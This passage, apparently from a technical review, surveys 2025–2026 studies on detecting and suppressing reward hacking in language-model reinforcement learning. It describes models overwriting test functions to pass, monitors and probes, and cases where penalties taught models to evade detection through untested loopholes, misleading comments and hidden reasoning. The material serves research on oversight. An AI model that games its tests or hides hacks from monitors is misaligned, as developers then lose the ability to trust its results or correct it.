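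Some hacking persisted under screening, even though no hack ever contributed to an update. The researchers suggest that correlated behaviour sustained it. Correct solutions that also overwrote the test function did not count as hacks, so they stayed in training with full reward and became more common. These solutions contain the same `def run_tests` that opens the exploit, so screening continued to reinforce it, while penalties discouraged it whenever it appeared in a hack.

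Imperfect monitors produced less predictable results. The researchers simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping a tenth of the perfect labels. With penalties, one of the three runs learned to hack, and the average hack rate was 15%. Part of the problem was the size of the penalty, which they had set equal to the reward of 3 for passing the tests. A hack that the monitor caught then earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, and one that it missed earned 3.5. If the monitor misses a fraction m of hacks, hacking pays better on average than failing unless

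penalty > 3 / (1 − m)

At a miss rate of 10%, the penalty must exceed 3.33. The researchers suggest 4, but note that a larger penalty would also do more harm to honest solutions flagged by mistake.

A probe with only 80% accuracy did better than the simulated monitor. With penalties, no run learned to hack, and the hack rate was 0%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. A simpler explanation is that accuracy does not distinguish false alarms from missed hacks. Each of these runs contained at most three hacks among about 51,000 rollouts, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms. The simulated monitor missed a tenth of the hacks, which then earned the full reward.

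The third monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks but flagged many harmless responses. Using it for penalties gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned to hack. Coding performance fell substantially with both methods. Across all monitors of equal accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance than penalties did. Wong and colleagues attribute the lower performance under penalties to GRPO's uniform credit, which spreads each penalty over harmless code. They suggest that token-level rewards might help, but did not test them.

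They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt that encourages the hack during training and removes the prompt afterwards. Its effect varied widely between runs, and the prompt that prevented the most hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

### A penalty from the model's activations

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, the study later retitled *From Rebound to Remedy*, used their "shortcut" direction to change the reward as well as to steer. Each rollout i receives a score for how far its activations point along the direction. They convert it to a z-score, zᵢ, by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. If zᵢ is positive, the more successful version of their method changes the reward to

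rᵢ′ = rᵢ × (1 − α σ(zᵢ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO then computes advantages from the changed rewards. The internal signal therefore changes the reward once per rollout, and all tokens in the rollout share the resulting advantage.

If the four hacks in the example group all have the same high score and the twelve failures all have the same low score, each hack has a z-score of 1.73. With Wu and Tang's rewards of 3.5 for a hack and 0.5 for a failure that compiles, α = 1 reduces the hack's reward to 0.53. This is still slightly above 0.5, so after normalisation the advantages are +1.73 for hacks and −0.58 for failures, the same as without a penalty. With α = 2, the hack's reward falls to −2.45 and the advantages change sign. In Wu and Tang's experiments, raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate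 from 84.0% to 24.9%, and raising it further made little difference.

| Model and method | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, language-model judge with penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no intervention | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, language-model judge with penalty | 23.6% | 4.3% |
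| Llama-3.2-3B, shortcut score | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, no intervention | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, shortcut score | 18.1% | 20.1% |

The shortcut score did better than the judge, and much better than steering along the same direction, which left Phi-4-mini hacking 72.3% of the time. But at α = 2, any rollout whose shortcut score is even slightly above the group's average loses all its reward, even if it is an honest solution. This seems to have done little harm. In an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

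Wu and Tang write that they read the score at the last token of the prompt, but all 16 rollouts share that token, so their scores would be identical, leaving no difference to penalise. The score presumably comes from somewhere in the response, but it is unclear where. Until that is settled, the method's success is only weak evidence of where these models decide to hack.

In roughly the first ten steps of the unpenalised training runs, many rollouts rewrote the test function but filled it with checks that their own solutions failed. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the function, this time with print statements that could not fail. The line `def run_tests` was common in both periods, but only the later version of the function earned the reward. Early in training, the tokens that determined whether a hack succeeded were therefore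 inside the function, where a penalty on `def run_tests` would not apply to them.

### Acting on selected data, the whole update or the prompt

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) also work with whole rollouts, but remove them outside the reinforcement learning update. For each response, they compute the change in a small set of added weights that would make the response more likely, then compress that change into a short vector called the fingerprint. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. A language model, standing in for a human expert, then examines 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks.

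To suppress hacking, the researchers stopped reinforcement learning before hacks took over, sampled new responses and kept those with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned the model on the responses that the fingerprints identified as honest. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, with hints that gave away the answers:

| Training | True accuracy, mathematics | True accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 48.4% | 36.5% |
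| Reinforcement learning with hints, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on random correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on responses selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on responses selected by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |

In mathematics, most of the advantage over no intervention came from stopping early, since the checkpoint already scored 30.5%. The fingerprints mattered more for code, where the other two selections made the model worse. A fingerprint adds up the contributions of all the tokens in the reasoning, so it can identify a suspicious response without showing which token made it suspicious.

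Gradient regularisation is broader still, because it acts on the whole update and does not need a monitor. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often exploit sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response causes a large change in the score. They therefore maximise

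J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with a language model as the judge. Without regularisation, the model's accuracy collapsed from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In similar runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the responses had fooled the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags.

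Overwriting a test function may not correspond to a sharp peak in the reward. Almost any function body that raises no error earns the full reward, so small changes to the hack don't affect its reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong.

A hack that depends on one token illustrates another weakness of the method. If the model hacks with probability p and earns 1 when it does, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the token's log-odds is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Penalising the square of this gradient slows the hack's growth while p is below 0.5 and speeds it up once p is above 0.5. The method could delay a hack, but it would not reverse one that already occurs more than half the time.

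*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that applies a KL penalty to the model's predictions at the prompt's tokens but not at the response's. On three tasks where ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100%, this penalty kept them below 3% and matched or improved true accuracy. Preserving how the model represents the task can apparently prevent hacking without anyone having to find the tokens in the response where the model decides to hack.

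### Methods that act on individual tokens

No published method appears to penalise the particular tokens that begin a reward hack, though researchers have developed the necessary techniques for other purposes.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adds a reward for each token to the ordinary GRPO advantage to improve reasoning. In the example group, a token reward of −3.46 at the fork would change its advantage from +1.73 to −1.73. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) penalises individual tokens, but only redundant ones in correct solutions that exceed a length budget. *VeriGate* (2026) gives each step of a solution its own advantage, to make a model that scores the steps harder to exploit.

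Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the closest method to a fork penalty in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers, rewarding each response according to how many others in its group gave the same answer. Under similar schemes, models learn to hack the reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Ye and colleagues computed the reward from the final answer but excluded the answer's tokens from the update, so training could reinforce only the reasoning before it.

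With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for ordinary majority voting and 43.9% for training with the correct answers. The majority-voting figure comes from its best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the later collapse. This shows that removing the reward from selected tokens can prevent a hack, but the case was unusually easy because the answer always appears inside a fixed marker. A coding hack has no such marker, and the tokens to exclude would differ between exploits.

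Using entropy to choose the tokens could increase reward hacking. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a common rule that adds a bonus to the advantage at tokens where the model is uncertain. If such a token begins a successful hack, training reinforces the hack more strongly than it would without the bonus.

### How a penalty can teach evasion

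Any penalty based on a detector more strongly reinforces the hacks that the detector misses. If the monitor catches three of the four hacks in the example and reduces their rewards to −1, the missed hack keeps its reward of 1, but its advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.32 because the group's average reward is lower.

If the monitor misses hacks at random, the harm is limited. The caught hacks have an advantage of −1.81 each, so the tokens that all four hacks share still receive a negative total. But if the monitor always misses one kind of hack, the tokens that distinguish that kind receive only the +2.32, and training makes that kind more likely.

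Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model had to combine given numbers into a target value and return both its solution and the test function. The monitor caught every test function that passed trivially, but no other hack. When penalised for detected hacks, the model stopped writing trivial tests and instead removed the check that each number was used only once. It did this in about 26% of rollouts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning, and the monitor detected none of these cases.

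In one of Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments, the hack was a single word. A model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and on some of them earned extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged all of these except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged responses, the model consistently wrote "indeed". The penalty applied to the whole response, but even a penalty on only the three flagged words would let the model earn the extra reward by writing "indeed".

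Ward and colleagues chose these monitors for their blind spots, so the results do not show how often evasion happens in practice. Wong and colleagues saw signs of evasion with more realistic monitors. In one run, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the language-model judge was often wrong. In another, the model added more code comments, some of them misleading, and the probe missed its hacks. In their later work, monitors that passed more information into training suppressed hacking better, but models also evaded them more often. A token-level penalty would pass on a lot of information because it would show the model exactly which token to replace.

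Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the directions in the original and trained models. But they report this only for models trained without the penalty, whose training did not reward evading it.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described this concern before these experiments, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). If training penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may stop writing it but continue to cheat, leaving a monitor without the sign it relied on.

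Ward and colleagues avoid this by keeping the monitor's output out of the reward. They add two small sets of weights to the model. Rollouts that the monitor flags update only the first set, and all others update both. After training, they delete the first set. The model has no incentive to hide its hacks, because hacks receive the same reward whether or not the monitor catches them. In the number game, deleting the first set reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. The method can fail if the model hacks so often that it produces no honest solutions to learn from. It also assigns updates by whole rollout. Because GRPO's loss is a sum over tokens, a developer could in principle send only the update from a suspected fork to the removable weights.

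### Penalising unfaithful reasoning

A developer can also penalise a model for hiding a hack rather than for the hack itself. The UK AISI team tested this after finding that a KL penalty made reasoning less faithful. The team removed about half of the unfaithful reasoning by limiting the KL penalty to the output tokens, and nearly all of it by subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful.

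The models still learned to hack, because a successful hack earned 4. Suppose that two rollouts in a group hack openly and earn 4, two hide the hack and earn 3.5, and twelve fail and earn 0. GRPO would give the open hacks an advantage of +1.88 and the hidden ones +1.57, so it would reinforce both. Once all 16 rollouts hack, their rewards differ only by the small penalty. If half of them are open, the open hacks get an advantage of +1 and the hidden ones −1, so training strongly favours open hacks.

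The near-perfect faithfulness score may be inflated, because the same judge supplied the penalty and measured the result. A model that had learned to satisfy the judge without being faithful would also have scored well. The researchers are unsure whether optimising for faithfulness could eventually make the reasoning less reliable.

Open hacking also roughly tripled the rate of misalignment on separate tests. The increase appeared both in models trained without a KL penalty and in models trained with a KL penalty and the penalty for unfaithful reasoning, so removing the KL penalty can't be the only cause. The researchers suggest that a model that repeatedly reasons its way to cheating may adopt cheating more generally, while one that has memorised an exploit may not. If so, making hacks easier for a monitor to catch could make the model behave worse on tasks where there is nothing to hack.
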